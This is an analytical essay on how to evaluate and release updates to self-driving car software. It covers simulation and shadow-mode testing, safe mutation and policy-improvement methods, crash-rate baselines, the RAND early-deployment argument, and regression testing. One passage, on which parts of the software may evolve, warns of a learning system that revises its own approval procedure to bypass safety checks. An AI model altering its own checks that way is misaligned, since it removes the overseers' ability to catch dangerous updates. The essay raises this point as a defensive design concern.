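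A simulator can score a candidate too high or too low. If it gives a 12 to a candidate that would really score 8, the company may release a regression. If it gives a 9 to a candidate that would really score 12, the company loses an improvement but nobody gets hurt. A large search makes the first error more likely because it picks out the highest scores, including those that are mistakenly high. This is a good reason to test the winning candidate further before releasing it, but it doesn't justify putting the candidate that scored 9 on the road, since the simulator's flaws are no evidence that that candidate is safe.

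### From recorded data to driverless cars

The safest tests use recorded data. The candidate processes sensor recordings, and engineers check whether it finds the pedestrians and traffic lights in them. They can test even very bad candidates this way without endangering anyone. Recordings reveal detection errors well because the scenes are real, but they are much less useful for testing a planner, because the recorded traffic can't respond to its choices. This made the open-loop scores misleading in the study by Li and colleagues.

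In simulation, a car can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone, and engineers can see what follows from each decision. But a simulation includes only the kinds of behaviour, weather and sensor faults that somebody has modelled. An ordinary simulation would also have missed the Tesla fault that appeared when a sleeping chip woke up. Engineers might have found it by putting the car's real computer to sleep, waking it and then feeding it simulated inputs.

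On a closed course, engineers can test the whole car away from public traffic. Dummies can stand in for pedestrians, but test staff could still get hurt. Engineers learn how the real brakes, tyres and sensors behave, but they have to stage each encounter, so they are unlikely to discover a hazard they had not thought of.

In shadow mode, the candidate runs in real traffic and computes what it would do, while the current release or a human driver controls the car. The candidate's decisions can't hurt anyone as long as it doesn't slow down or disturb the software that is driving. Shadow mode can therefore be safer than a closed course, and a company with a large fleet may use it first. It shows how the candidate perceives real traffic in far more places than a test team could visit.

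Some cars don't have enough computing power to run a second driving program. In *Design Criteria to Architect Continuous Experimentation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Giaimo and Berger (2017) describe running extra software in "piggyback" mode and note that manufacturers usually install just enough computing power for a car's existing tasks. Their test vehicles also produced about 300 megabytes of data a second, or more than a terabyte an hour, which is too much for a large fleet to send back. A company might upload only the moments when the candidate and the release disagree, but it would then miss any mistake that both make.

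Shadow mode might have caught Waymo's school-bus fault if the cars had met enough stopped school buses. The old version would have kept waiting while the new one planned to drive on, and the disagreement would have shown up in the data.

Shadow mode can't show how other people would react to the candidate. Suppose the candidate would merge into a gap, but the released version, which is controlling the car, waits. The driver behind closes the gap, so nobody finds out whether that driver would have braked for the candidate. From then on, the candidate is responding to a situation that its own choice would have changed. Engineers can continue the scene in simulation, but they have to model the other driver's reaction.

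Giaimo and Berger discuss switching on trial software in part of a fleet, possibly without telling the users. They cite a popular search engine that runs about 250 experiments a day to improve its software. A bad variant of a search engine gives people poor results, but trial software that controls a car, instead of running in shadow mode, can injure the passengers or anyone nearby.

With a trained safety driver on board, the candidate can control the car in public traffic. Other road users now react to what it does, and the driver takes over when it makes a mistake. If the driver reacts too late, anyone in or near the car could get hurt. After a takeover, engineers also can't see what would have happened without it, so they have to estimate whether the car would have crashed.

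A safety driver can make it possible to try even a very poor version of the software. Osborne Clarke's *Is there a better way for autonomous cars to learn to drive?* describes how the company Wayve taught a car in 15 to 20 minutes to follow a lane. The car started from scratch and learned by trial and error, using a single camera. Following a lane is a simple task, though, and the safety driver would have much less time to correct a mistake at a busy junction.

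Customers who supervise their own cars drive many more miles on more varied roads than test staff do, so they reveal rarer faults. But they have less training and may have learned to expect the old version's mistakes. A regression could hurt them, their passengers, or other people who never agreed to take part. Drivers may also correct a mistake without reporting it, so the company can miss faults despite the extra miles.

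If a car has no driver, nobody on board can correct a wrong decision, and a remote assistant may not be able to react in time. Driverless operation shows how the car copes by itself, including how it recovers from its own mistakes, but it puts passengers and other road users at risk. A small fleet can also drive for months without encountering a rare hazard.

A company can try candidates of any quality on recorded data and in simulation. It can also try them in shadow mode if it isolates them from the controls, and on a closed course if it keeps people out of the way. Before a candidate controls a car in public traffic, the company needs either good evidence that the candidate is no worse than the current version or a safety driver who can reliably catch its mistakes.

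### Limiting the loss when a car learns on the road

Some researchers want cars to keep learning while they drive. A bad version of the software could then affect real traffic, so they have looked for ways to limit how much worse a new version can be.

One approach is to keep each mutation small in its effect on behaviour. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, start from the fact that randomly changing thousands or millions of weights is likely to break a network. Some weights hardly affect the output, while others affect it a great deal. The researchers record the situations that the parent network met, run the mutated network on the same situations and measure how much the outputs differ:

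$$\text{Divergence} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\left(\text{NN}(X_i; w)_k - \text{NN}(X_i; w+\delta)_k\right)^2$$

Here $X_i$ is one of $I$ recorded situations, $w$ stands for the parent's weights, $\delta$ is the mutation and $k$ indexes the network's outputs. The simplest method is to pick a random mutation and scale it until the divergence reaches a chosen value. A more precise method is to calculate how sensitive the outputs are to each weight, then divide that weight's mutation by its sensitivity.

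Lehman and colleagues tested these methods on mazes and a number puzzle, and none of the tests involved driving on a road. In a maze task using a network with 16 hidden layers, only one method, which was sensitivity-based, succeeded in all 20 runs, and simple scaling did poorly. In a 3D maze that the network received as raw pixels, two sensitivity-based methods succeeded significantly more often than ordinary mutation.

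"Safe" here means that the mutation is unlikely to wreck what the network can already do. The method does not take performance into account, so the new network may do worse than its parent. An average can also hide a large change in one situation. A mutation that shifts the steering output by 0.1 in each of 100 situations has the same divergence as one that shifts it by 1 in a single situation, which could be one with a pedestrian in the road, and leaves the other 99 unchanged.

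Another approach, safe policy improvement, does measure performance. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, applied it to a planner as follows:

1. Drive with the current policy and record the trips. Use a third of them to train a candidate and keep the rest for testing.
2. Estimate from the test trips how well the candidate would have scored.
3. Resample those estimates 2,000 times to find a lower bound that the candidate's average score should exceed with 90% confidence.
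4. Adopt the candidate if the lower bound is higher than the current policy's score. Otherwise keep the current policy and collect more trips.

The second step scores the candidate before it has driven at all. It gives more weight to trips in which the candidate would have been likelier than the current policy to take the recorded actions:

$$X_i = R(\tau_i)\prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{can}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{cur}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

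$R(\tau_i)$ is the score of trip $i$. Each fraction divides the candidate's probability of choosing action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ by the current policy's probability. The estimates are right on average if the current policy sometimes takes every action the candidate might take, and if traffic stays the same. But individual estimates can vary so much that a few trips determine the result. If the candidate is 10% more likely than the current policy to choose each action over 50 steps, the trip's weight is $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. If it is 10% less likely, the weight is about 0.005.

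Hu and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they call the improvement "monotonic", meaning that performance never falls from one policy to the next. Even if the statistics work as intended, about one in ten candidates that are no better than the current policy can pass a 90% test. If the learner submits ten such candidates and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one will pass is about 65%. The method also treats the current policy's measured score as exact, although it comes from the same limited set of trips.

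The guarantee applies only to the total score, which combines speed, comfort, distance from other vehicles and collisions. Early in training, the scores for comfort and risk fell because the planner drove aggressively to gain speed. A safety reviewer would want to know about those drops even if the total score had risen.

The researchers tested the planner only in simulation. Early in training, the car hit a truck that cut in 15 metres ahead. Once fully trained, the planner avoided a collision in all 100 test runs of this scenario, and its success rate was 20 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary reinforcement-learning planner. On a congested three-lane freeway, its success rate was 21 points higher. The tests did not include junctions or pedestrians.

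Dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning instead keeps a baseline driver available. An earlier version, described in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021), let the learned policy intervene only when a rule-based driver seemed to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy was high. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the newer method matched or outperformed the baseline driver at every stage, in simulation and on an experimental vehicle.

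The team used the technology in vehicles at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics, according to CGTN (2023). The team's leader, Yang Diange, said large-scale tests on open roads were still to come, Ukranews reported.

*Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a closely related method from the same group. Ten networks, each trained on a different random selection of the driving data, estimate how well the drive will go if the car takes the learner's action now and the baseline planner drives from then on. The car takes the learner's action if the average estimate favours it, enough of the networks agree, and they have trained on enough similar situations. Otherwise, it follows the baseline planner.

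If the estimates were exact, the car could never do worse than the baseline on the chosen measure, because it would depart from it only for an action at least as good. In practice the estimates can be wrong, even when ten networks agree, because networks trained on similar data can all make the same mistake. Switching to the baseline also can't make every situation safe. If the learner has already steered the car in front of a truck, switching to a cautious planner may leave the car braking in the truck's path.

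Zhou and colleagues tested the method on simulated left turns at a junction without traffic lights, measuring each success rate over 1,000 attempts. The guarded car's success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% during training. A learner without the guard did worse than the baseline until about 120,000 training steps, so the guard prevented the temporary loss, at least in this test. But the guarded car failed about a third of its turns at first, so a guarantee of matching the baseline is of little use if the baseline is poor.

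The learner earned 1 point for getting through the junction and nothing if it collided or got stuck, so a crash scored no worse than getting stuck. Suppose the baseline gets stuck in 30 of 100 turns and collides in 3, while the learner gets stuck in 5 and collides in 10. The learner succeeds 85 times and the baseline 67, so the method would favour the learner even though it crashes more than three times as often. Gong and colleagues recommend measuring different harms separately, which would reveal the increase in collisions.

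These results are too limited to justify letting driverless cars learn on public roads. Some members of the same group have since proposed a planner that doesn't learn on the vehicle. In *Dynamically local-enhancement planner for large-scale autonomous driving*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) summarise local driving habits, such as how readily people yield, and store the summaries in the car's map. The car looks up the summary for its location, and the planner's weights stay fixed. They aim for the planner to do at least as well as a shared baseline in every region, and they tested it in simulation. With this design, the learning and any temporary drop in performance can stay in the data centre. But a new map can change how the car drives even if the software stays the same, so a company would have to test map updates as carefully as software updates.

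### Which parts of the software may evolve

The computer scientist John Regehr has proposed that software may evolve if people can treat it as a black box and check from outside that it works correctly, but not if they must understand and maintain its logic. He considered excluding all safety-critical software but decided that this was too broad. Engineers can evolve the valve timings of a car engine, for instance, because they can test the result and don't need to know how the search found it. His example of logic that should not evolve is a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run. Its parts are so closely connected that he doubts random changes could repair more than the simplest bugs.

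Some parts of driving software meet this standard. Engineers don't need to understand why a particular learning rate works, because they can test the resulting detection network on labelled images. Checking a planned path is also easier than creating one, and Waymo's validation layer relies on this. However, that layer can't protect a pedestrian the car has failed to detect.

Driving as a whole does not meet the standard. Engineers can run an engine across its whole range of speeds and loads, but they can't test every way a child, a cyclist and a parked van might combine at a junction. Often they can't say exactly what the correct response would be. Other road users also change their behaviour in response to the car, so a new version partly creates the conditions it has to handle.

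Regehr requires that people be able to understand the logic, but engineers can't read a driving policy in a neural network's weights, whether evolution or ordinary retraining produced them. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude many ordinary driving networks as well as evolved ones. A more practical version would let a search change the parts that engineers can test from outside, while people write and maintain the safety checks. The search should not be able to change those checks or the rules for approving updates. Gong and colleagues warn that if a system revises its approval procedure to bypass safety checks, the change can affect many later updates.

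## Choosing the baseline and deciding whether any loss is acceptable

Suppose that a candidate would have 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, and compare it with four baselines (all the rates are invented):

| Baseline | Injury crashes per million miles | The candidate would have |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release | 1.2 | 25% more |
| Average human driver | 4.0 | 62.5% fewer |
| Attentive human driver | 2.0 | 25% fewer |
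| State of the art | 0.75 | twice as many |

The public would be safer if the company kept the previous release, even though it could truthfully announce that this candidate crashes far less often than human drivers do.

For someone approving an update, the previous release is the most important baseline, because the company can keep using it. The comparison is also fairly clean, since both versions drive the same cars on the same streets and the company counts crashes in the same way. But this baseline can get worse over time. If a company accepts a 2% higher crash rate with each release, its cars will crash about 22% more often after ten releases ($1.02^{10} \approx 1.22$). Also comparing each candidate with the best earlier release would reveal the decline.

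### Driverless cars and average human drivers

The newest independent crash-rate study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways.

Companies had to report even trivial bumps to NHTSA, while people often don't report crashes to the police. So the researchers read the companies' description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name on it. They began with 977 incidents from all companies and excluded about a quarter, mostly because they were not really crashes, happened off public roads or involved a person driving. Of the remaining 736, they judged 159 possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved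 Waymo cars with no driver.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two such crashes there.

Waymo's own published comparison covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. It shows 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 84% fewer in Austin. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths.

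The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends heavily on how researchers calculate the human rate. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, but the same adjustment would raise Teoh and colleagues' estimate only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to location. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Waymo's cars have a lower crash rate than human drivers on either calculation.

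Injury figures are harder to interpret when some of the cars are empty. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28.1% of a sample of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 65.6% of human crashes. Among driverless cars with passengers the share was 43.8%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Having nobody in the car prevents injuries even if an update has made the car drive worse. Waymo points out that crashes in which an airbag went off, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the car, also fell by 82%.

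These studies can't show whether a particular update made the cars worse. Teoh and colleagues' data end in December 2024, before the release that caused the school-bus fault, and both comparisons pool many releases. Even a large regression could go unnoticed because the cars do so much better than human drivers. Waymo's rate of single-vehicle crashes was 85% below the human rate, so if an update doubled it, it would still be 70% below.

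### Attentive drivers and the state of the art

The average human crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, distracted or driving aggressively. Teoh and colleagues therefore caution that a system that crashes less often than humans is not necessarily safe.

One stricter baseline is drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

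Waymo uses a harder test before it releases software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of a sober driver whose eyes are always on the danger. No real population drives like this, since everyone looks away from the road sometimes. The model's reaction times come from human data. It simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts whichever works best, though a real driver would have to choose one. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it was responding to someone else's mistake.

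Waymo tests the candidate and the model driver in the same emergencies, mostly in simulation, and requires the candidate to do at least as well. This gives a result for each type of emergency but not a crash rate per mile. Nobody knows how many miles people drive while fully attentive, so the attentive driver's rate in the first table could not come from crash records.

The state of the art is hard to identify because most companies don't publish their mileage. Waymo has the best published record, but a competitor with no published record might be better or much worse. Independent testing could help. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times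 as often as an average human driver, and showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested.

Suppose instead that a system beats human drivers but falls short of the state of the art, like the candidate in the first table. Whether it makes the roads safer depends on whose driving it replaces. Each million miles that it takes over from average human drivers prevents 2.5 injury crashes. Each million that it takes from the best system adds 0.75. If $q$ is the share of its miles that people would otherwise have driven, and the best system would have driven the rest, it breaks even when

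$$4q + 0.75(1-q) = 1.5$$

This gives $q \approx 0.23$, so the candidate reduces injuries if more than about 23% of its miles replace human driving. Banning every system except the best could lead to more deaths if the best company can't serve every city.

A company usually can't install a competitor's software, which may need different sensors. If an update improves on the company's previous release, the fact that a competitor's cars drive better is not by itself a reason to block it. The competitor's cars do show that better driving is possible, so the company should find out why its own do worse. The company has much less excuse for releasing an update that drives worse than its previous release, which already works in its cars.

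### New failures behind a better total

An update can improve the total and still make some situations more dangerous. Suppose engineers run 10,000 test scenarios. The old version fails 100 of them and the new one fails 80:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passed** | 9,870 | 30 |
| **Old version failed** | 50 | 50 |

The new version fixes 50 failures and introduces 30. The share of new failures is

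$$\frac{\text{scenarios the old version passed and the new one fails}}{\text{all scenarios}} = \frac{30}{10{,}000} = 0.3\%$$

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls this share the negative flip rate. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), which concerns language software, divides this rate by the new version's total failure rate. Here the result is 0.3% / 0.8%, or 37.5%, so the update introduced more than a third of the new version's failures.

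A rule against any new failure would block almost every retrained network, including ones that would save lives. The planner experiments by Li and colleagues showed that some new failures are due to chance. A reviewer needs to know which scenarios produce the new failures and whether the failures recur when engineers repeat the test.

Now suppose all 30 new failures involve children near buses. If the test set contains 200 such scenarios and the old version failed two of them, the failure rate in this group rises from 1% to 15% even if the update fixed both old failures. If the 30 new failures were spread randomly across the test set, we would expect fewer than one in this group, so they almost certainly share a cause, as Waymo's school-bus violations did.

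The update could then increase the total harm even though it reduces the number of failures. If all the scenarios are equally common on the road, total harm rises whenever the average new failure is more than $50/30 \approx 1.7$ times as harmful as the average fixed one. Hitting a child is far more than 1.7 times as bad as scraping a parked car. If scenarios with children and buses are unusually rare, the new failures count for less, so engineers also need to estimate how often the cars will meet each situation. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests do not weight scenarios by how often they occur.

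A reviewer should block this release. The old version handles all 30 scenarios, and the engineers can keep it in the cars while they look for the cause. If the 50 fixes are urgent, the company could install the new version but keep the cars off school-bus routes when buses are running.

The decision is harder if the new failures are rare and the company can't avoid them. An update might prevent 20 serious crashes a year across the fleet but cause one in a situation that the old version handled. Blocking it would mean 19 more serious crashes a year. But the new crash may hurt someone who would not have been hurt in any of the other 20. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a lower total risk than human drivers is not enough for acceptable safety, and lists fairness and the transfer of risk between groups among the things a total leaves out.

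In Waymo's collision-avoidance tests, Kusano and colleagues group scenarios by the type of conflict and the road user involved. The candidate must do well enough in each group, but it need not match the model driver in every variation. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo sets criteria at several levels of grouping, aiming to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". The engineering standards that the paper follows define unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

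The choice of groups affects which losses a test can detect. If Waymo put all pedestrians in one group, better detection of adults could offset worse detection of children. Very small groups would contain too few scenarios to distinguish a real loss from chance.

### The argument for accepting imperfect cars early

The best-known argument for tolerating imperfect self-driving cars comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises *The Enemy of Good*, a report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. *The Enemy of Good* compares allowing the cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

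The argument has six premises:

1. Human drivers cause a great many deaths, with more than 37,000 people killed on US roads in 2016.
2. The first self-driving cars on sale would already be slightly safer than the average human driver.
3. They would mostly replace human driving.
4. They would improve faster if they drove more miles among the public.
5. Waiting would delay both this improvement and the spread of the cars.
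6. Policymakers should try to minimise the total number of deaths over time, whoever the victims are.

If all six are true, governments should allow the cars as soon as they are slightly safer than people. Kalra and Groves tested this policy with a model of 500 possible futures, varying how fast the cars improved and spread, among other things. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their finding that allowing the cars early saved more lives in the short term "in nearly all conditions". In the long term, it saved more lives in every combination they explored.

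In one example, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of US miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved about 1.1 million lives. If the cars go on sale in 2040 instead, when they are nearly perfect, people adopt them faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

A simplified version of the calculation shows where the lives come from. The number saved in year $t$ is roughly

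$$L_t = D_t \, m_t \, r_t$$

where $D_t$ is the number of deaths without self-driving cars, $m_t$ is the share of miles that these cars drive, and $r_t$ is how much safer they are. With 40,000 deaths a year, cars that drive 5% of the miles and are 10% safer save 200 lives. Cars that drive 80% of the miles and are 90% safer save 28,800. The slightly safer cars of the first years therefore save few people directly. Nearly all of the benefit comes later, and the argument depends on early sales bringing it forward.

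The second premise is better supported now than it was in 2017, at least for Waymo, whose measured advantage in crashes is far above 10%. The results for Autoware.Universe show that it can't be assumed for every company. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said this did not influence the peer-reviewed report.

### Consent, uncertainty and other ways to learn

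One objection is that the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) criticises ordinary risk management for moving risk from one party to another without consent. It draws on questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, such as whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, have any say in it, and know the relevant facts. A pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi may not benefit from the service and has no way of knowing that the car's software changed the night before.

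Pedestrians don't consent to the risk from human drivers either. If self-driving cars make the streets safer for everyone, it's hard to see who is wronged. But this argument doesn't apply to a group whose risk goes up, such as the children near buses in the earlier example.

*AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, presents two opposing comparisons with medicine. A neurosurgeon argued that driverless cars work so well that society should expand their use quickly, just as doctors end a trial early when a treatment is clearly saving lives. A writer who had published a book on driverless cars replied that regulators would halt a drug trial that had killed so many people, and that a drug company can't excuse deaths by saying that cancer patients would have died anyway.

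The second comparison, with drug trials, is weak as an argument about deaths. As one of Schneier's readers pointed out, people do die during trials, and researchers check whether more die with the treatment than without it. The comparison is stronger as an argument about consent, because trial patients have agreed to take part. Trials also have people who monitor the results and can stop the trial, a safeguard worth copying when a company releases new software.

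Another objection is that nobody knows how safe the cars are when they go on sale. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point out that RAND's model assumed perfect knowledge of their safety. A company may believe that its cars are 10% safer than human drivers when they are 20% more dangerous. Early sales would then cause additional deaths until somebody noticed. Kalra acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

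The later gain is also uncertain. Kalra warned that a public backlash against one crash could halt the industry, and Teoh and colleagues note that notorious crashes by an Uber test car in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi were enough to shut down those companies' programmes. Kalra thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

It's also doubtful how much a company needs to expose the public to the new software in order to learn. Some learning needs real driving, but the company can learn a great deal from recordings, simulation and shadow mode before the candidate's mistakes can hurt anyone, which weakens the fourth premise.

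### Replacing a good release with a worse one

RAND's argument is about replacing human drivers with self-driving cars, and its second premise is that the cars are safer than the drivers they replace. An update usually replaces an earlier release of the same software, so the premise fails if the update is more dangerous than that release.

The candidate in the first table shows the difference. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week covers 20 million miles in ten weeks. Over that distance, average human drivers would have 80 injury crashes, the candidate 30 and the previous release 24. The company could say that the candidate had prevented 50 injury crashes compared with human drivers, but keeping the previous release would have prevented 56.

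A temporary loss of safety can reduce total crashes only if releasing the worse candidate makes a better version arrive sooner. Suppose the next version will have 0.9 injury crashes per million miles. Each week that it arrives earlier prevents 0.6 crashes compared with the previous release, while each week with the worse candidate causes 0.6 more. To prevent more crashes than it causes, a candidate used for ten weeks would have to bring the better version forward by more than ten weeks. This is possible only if engineers learn something from the candidate on public roads that they couldn't learn in safer ways.

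The argument is stronger if the update lets the cars replace more human driving. Suppose the candidate can serve a new city that the previous release can't handle, and drives a million miles a week there. It would prevent 2.5 injury crashes a week in the new city and cause 0.6 more in the old ones. Total injury crashes would fall, but the company could reduce them further by keeping the previous release in the old cities. It would need a good reason not to, such as being unable to maintain two versions safely.

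Sometimes the previous release is no longer safe, for example because it has a security hole or a newly discovered fault. The company then has to compare the update with that release, including its known problems, and with taking the cars off the road. An update that makes parking slightly clumsier is worth accepting if it stops the cars from hitting cyclists, but a reviewer should still ask whether the engineers could release the cyclist fix alone.

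### Positive Trust Balance

In these examples the crash rates are known, but a real reviewer has only estimates. A common standard, positive risk balance, requires a self-driving car to be safer than a human driver. Koopman and Wagner argue that a company can't prove this with confidence before release, because measuring the rarest accidents would take too many miles of driving. Repeating that much road testing for every software update would also be too expensive.

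They propose Positive Trust Balance, which asks a company to do four things:

- Test and analyse the system as thoroughly as is practicable, until the evidence supports a reasonable expectation that it is safe enough.
- Follow sound engineering practice, for example by never training a network on the data reserved for checking its safety.
- Watch the system closely after release, including near misses, and correct the causes before people are hurt.
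- Maintain a safety culture in which staff don't lower the standard because they can fix problems later.

Koopman and Wagner wrote about whether to put self-driving cars on the road at all, but their approach, Positive Trust Balance, can be adapted to updates by using the previous release as the baseline. Suppose the previous release has 1.2 injury crashes per million miles, and the best estimate for a new candidate is 1.1, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 1.6. A rule that required near-certainty that the candidate is no worse would block it, because its rate could plausibly be above 1.2. Positive Trust Balance could allow it, because the company expects an improvement and has committed to finding out quickly if it is wrong.

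It would not allow the candidate in the first table, which the company expects to be worse. Koopman and Wagner reject the argument that the first version can have low goals because later updates will fix the bugs. They also say that no developer should release a system it suspects is unacceptably dangerous and then wait for several fatal crashes before acting.

The approach sets no limit on how wide the range of uncertainty may be, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite decisions about the same candidate. Safety culture is hard to measure, and a company under pressure to release may judge its own too generously. Monitoring helps only if someone notices the problem and acts. Waymo monitors its cars closely, yet software with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about two months.

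The consent objection also remains, since the public bears the risk while the company finds out whether its estimate was right. But requiring proof before every update would also endanger people by delaying fixes for faults in cars already on the road. Positive Trust Balance is a reasonable way to choose between those risks if the company limits how many people an uncertain release can affect and keeps the previous release ready to reinstall.

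## Testing a candidate before release

Positive Trust Balance requires a reasonable expectation that a candidate is safe enough, and most of the evidence for that has to come from testing. A company can do the work in this order:

1. List what the change can affect.
2. Rerun scenarios from earlier testing.
3. Search for new scenarios in which the candidate and the previous release behave differently.
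4. Estimate how often the candidate would crash.
5. Review the evidence.
6. Decide whether to release the candidate, and under what limits.

### Listing what a change can affect

Engineers use change-impact analysis to find which parts of the driving software an update can affect. If the software consists of separate modules, they can start with the messages the modules exchange. Each module publishes its output under a topic, and other modules subscribe to the topics they need, as Shin explains in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). If engineers change how the software predicts other road users' movements, the list of subscribers shows which modules will receive different inputs. The engineers then have to check which modules use those modules' outputs, and so on down to the steering and brakes.

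A change can also undermine old test results. Developers of safety-critical systems often write a safety case, an argument that the system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat and Graydon (2014) warn that a change can invalidate some of this evidence and that the effect may not be obvious. Suppose an old braking test was based on the car detecting a pedestrian 80 metres away, and a new detector detects pedestrians only within 60 metres. The test no longer shows that the car can stop in time, even though the brakes are the same.

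*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists an impact assessment and a retesting plan among the evidence for a change, and calls for an updated and approved safety case at the end. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) has a similar procedure and includes a case study of Wayve's AV2.0, an end-to-end system in which one trained model handles most of the processing from sensor data to driving.

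End-to-end systems are hard to analyse this way because they have few internal messages to trace. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, argues that in autonomous systems generally, engineers can't assume a change will have only local effects. After retraining a network, they should assume that any of its behaviour may have changed. They can still use the analysis to decide where to test most thoroughly, but it is a poor basis for skipping tests.

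### Rerunning old scenarios

Rerunning old tests after a change is called regression testing. It can take a long time, so Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, studied which tests to run first and which to leave out. They simulated seven vehicle models with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping on up to 22 stretches of road. The original software passed all 224 resulting tests, which took 59 hours to run.

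The researchers then made five harmful updates. One, for example, limited the cruise control to 10% of its braking force, and another made the lane-keeping software plan 7 steps ahead instead of 30. Each update failed between 7 and 46 of the relevant tests.

The CRISP method orders tests by the margin by which the old version passed each one, starting with the smallest. If a car must stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead and the old version never came closer than 25, its margin was 5 metres. On average, a failing test came 26th in this order, compared with 57th in a random order. But on an update that cut the following distance from 20 metres to 10, CRISP took nine tests to find the first failure, while random ordering took about three.

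CRISP can also skip tests. If all seven vehicles had similar margins on a road, it tests only the one with the smallest margin and assumes the others would get the same result. At the most aggressive setting, this saved about 3 of the 9.5 hours needed to test the lane-keeping updates. But for the update that shortened the planning horizon, it missed 17 of the 25 failures (68%).

Saving three hours is not worth missing 17 failures, especially as the tests can run in parallel. With 60 computers, a company could finish all 224 tests in about an hour. Engineers should run the full set before approving a release, but running the riskiest tests first lets them reject a bad candidate sooner.

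Even the full set of old tests covers only situations that somebody has already thought of or met on the road, so a candidate can pass them all and still have a fault.

### Searching for scenarios where two versions differ

To find such faults, engineers can run both versions in new scenarios and compare how they drive. A difference alone doesn't show that either version is worse, because two slightly different paths can be equally safe. There is also often no single correct path or speed to compare either version with.

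In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) get around this by checking how each version responds when the scene changes. If a pedestrian appears on the crossing ahead, the car should slow down. Engineers can check this without knowing exactly how fast the car should go. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. The researchers used 11 of them. Five are for changes that should make the car slow down, such as rain or nightfall, and six are for changes that should not affect its steering, such as a different obstacle size.

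Their program, CoCoMagic, searches for scenes in which one version breaks a rule much more badly than the other. Each test gets the score

$$\text{Diff} = \left|\max(E_{\text{new}},0) - \max(E_{\text{old}},0)\right|$$

where $E$ measures how far a version departs from the rule, and a negative value means that it obeyed. The search works as follows:

1. Create a small population of traffic scenes and another of changes to make to them, such as adding a pedestrian.
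2. Combine scenes with changes, and run both versions in each scene before and after the change.
3. Give each scene and each change the highest score it reached in any combination.
4. Breed new scenes and new changes from those that scored well, and repeat.

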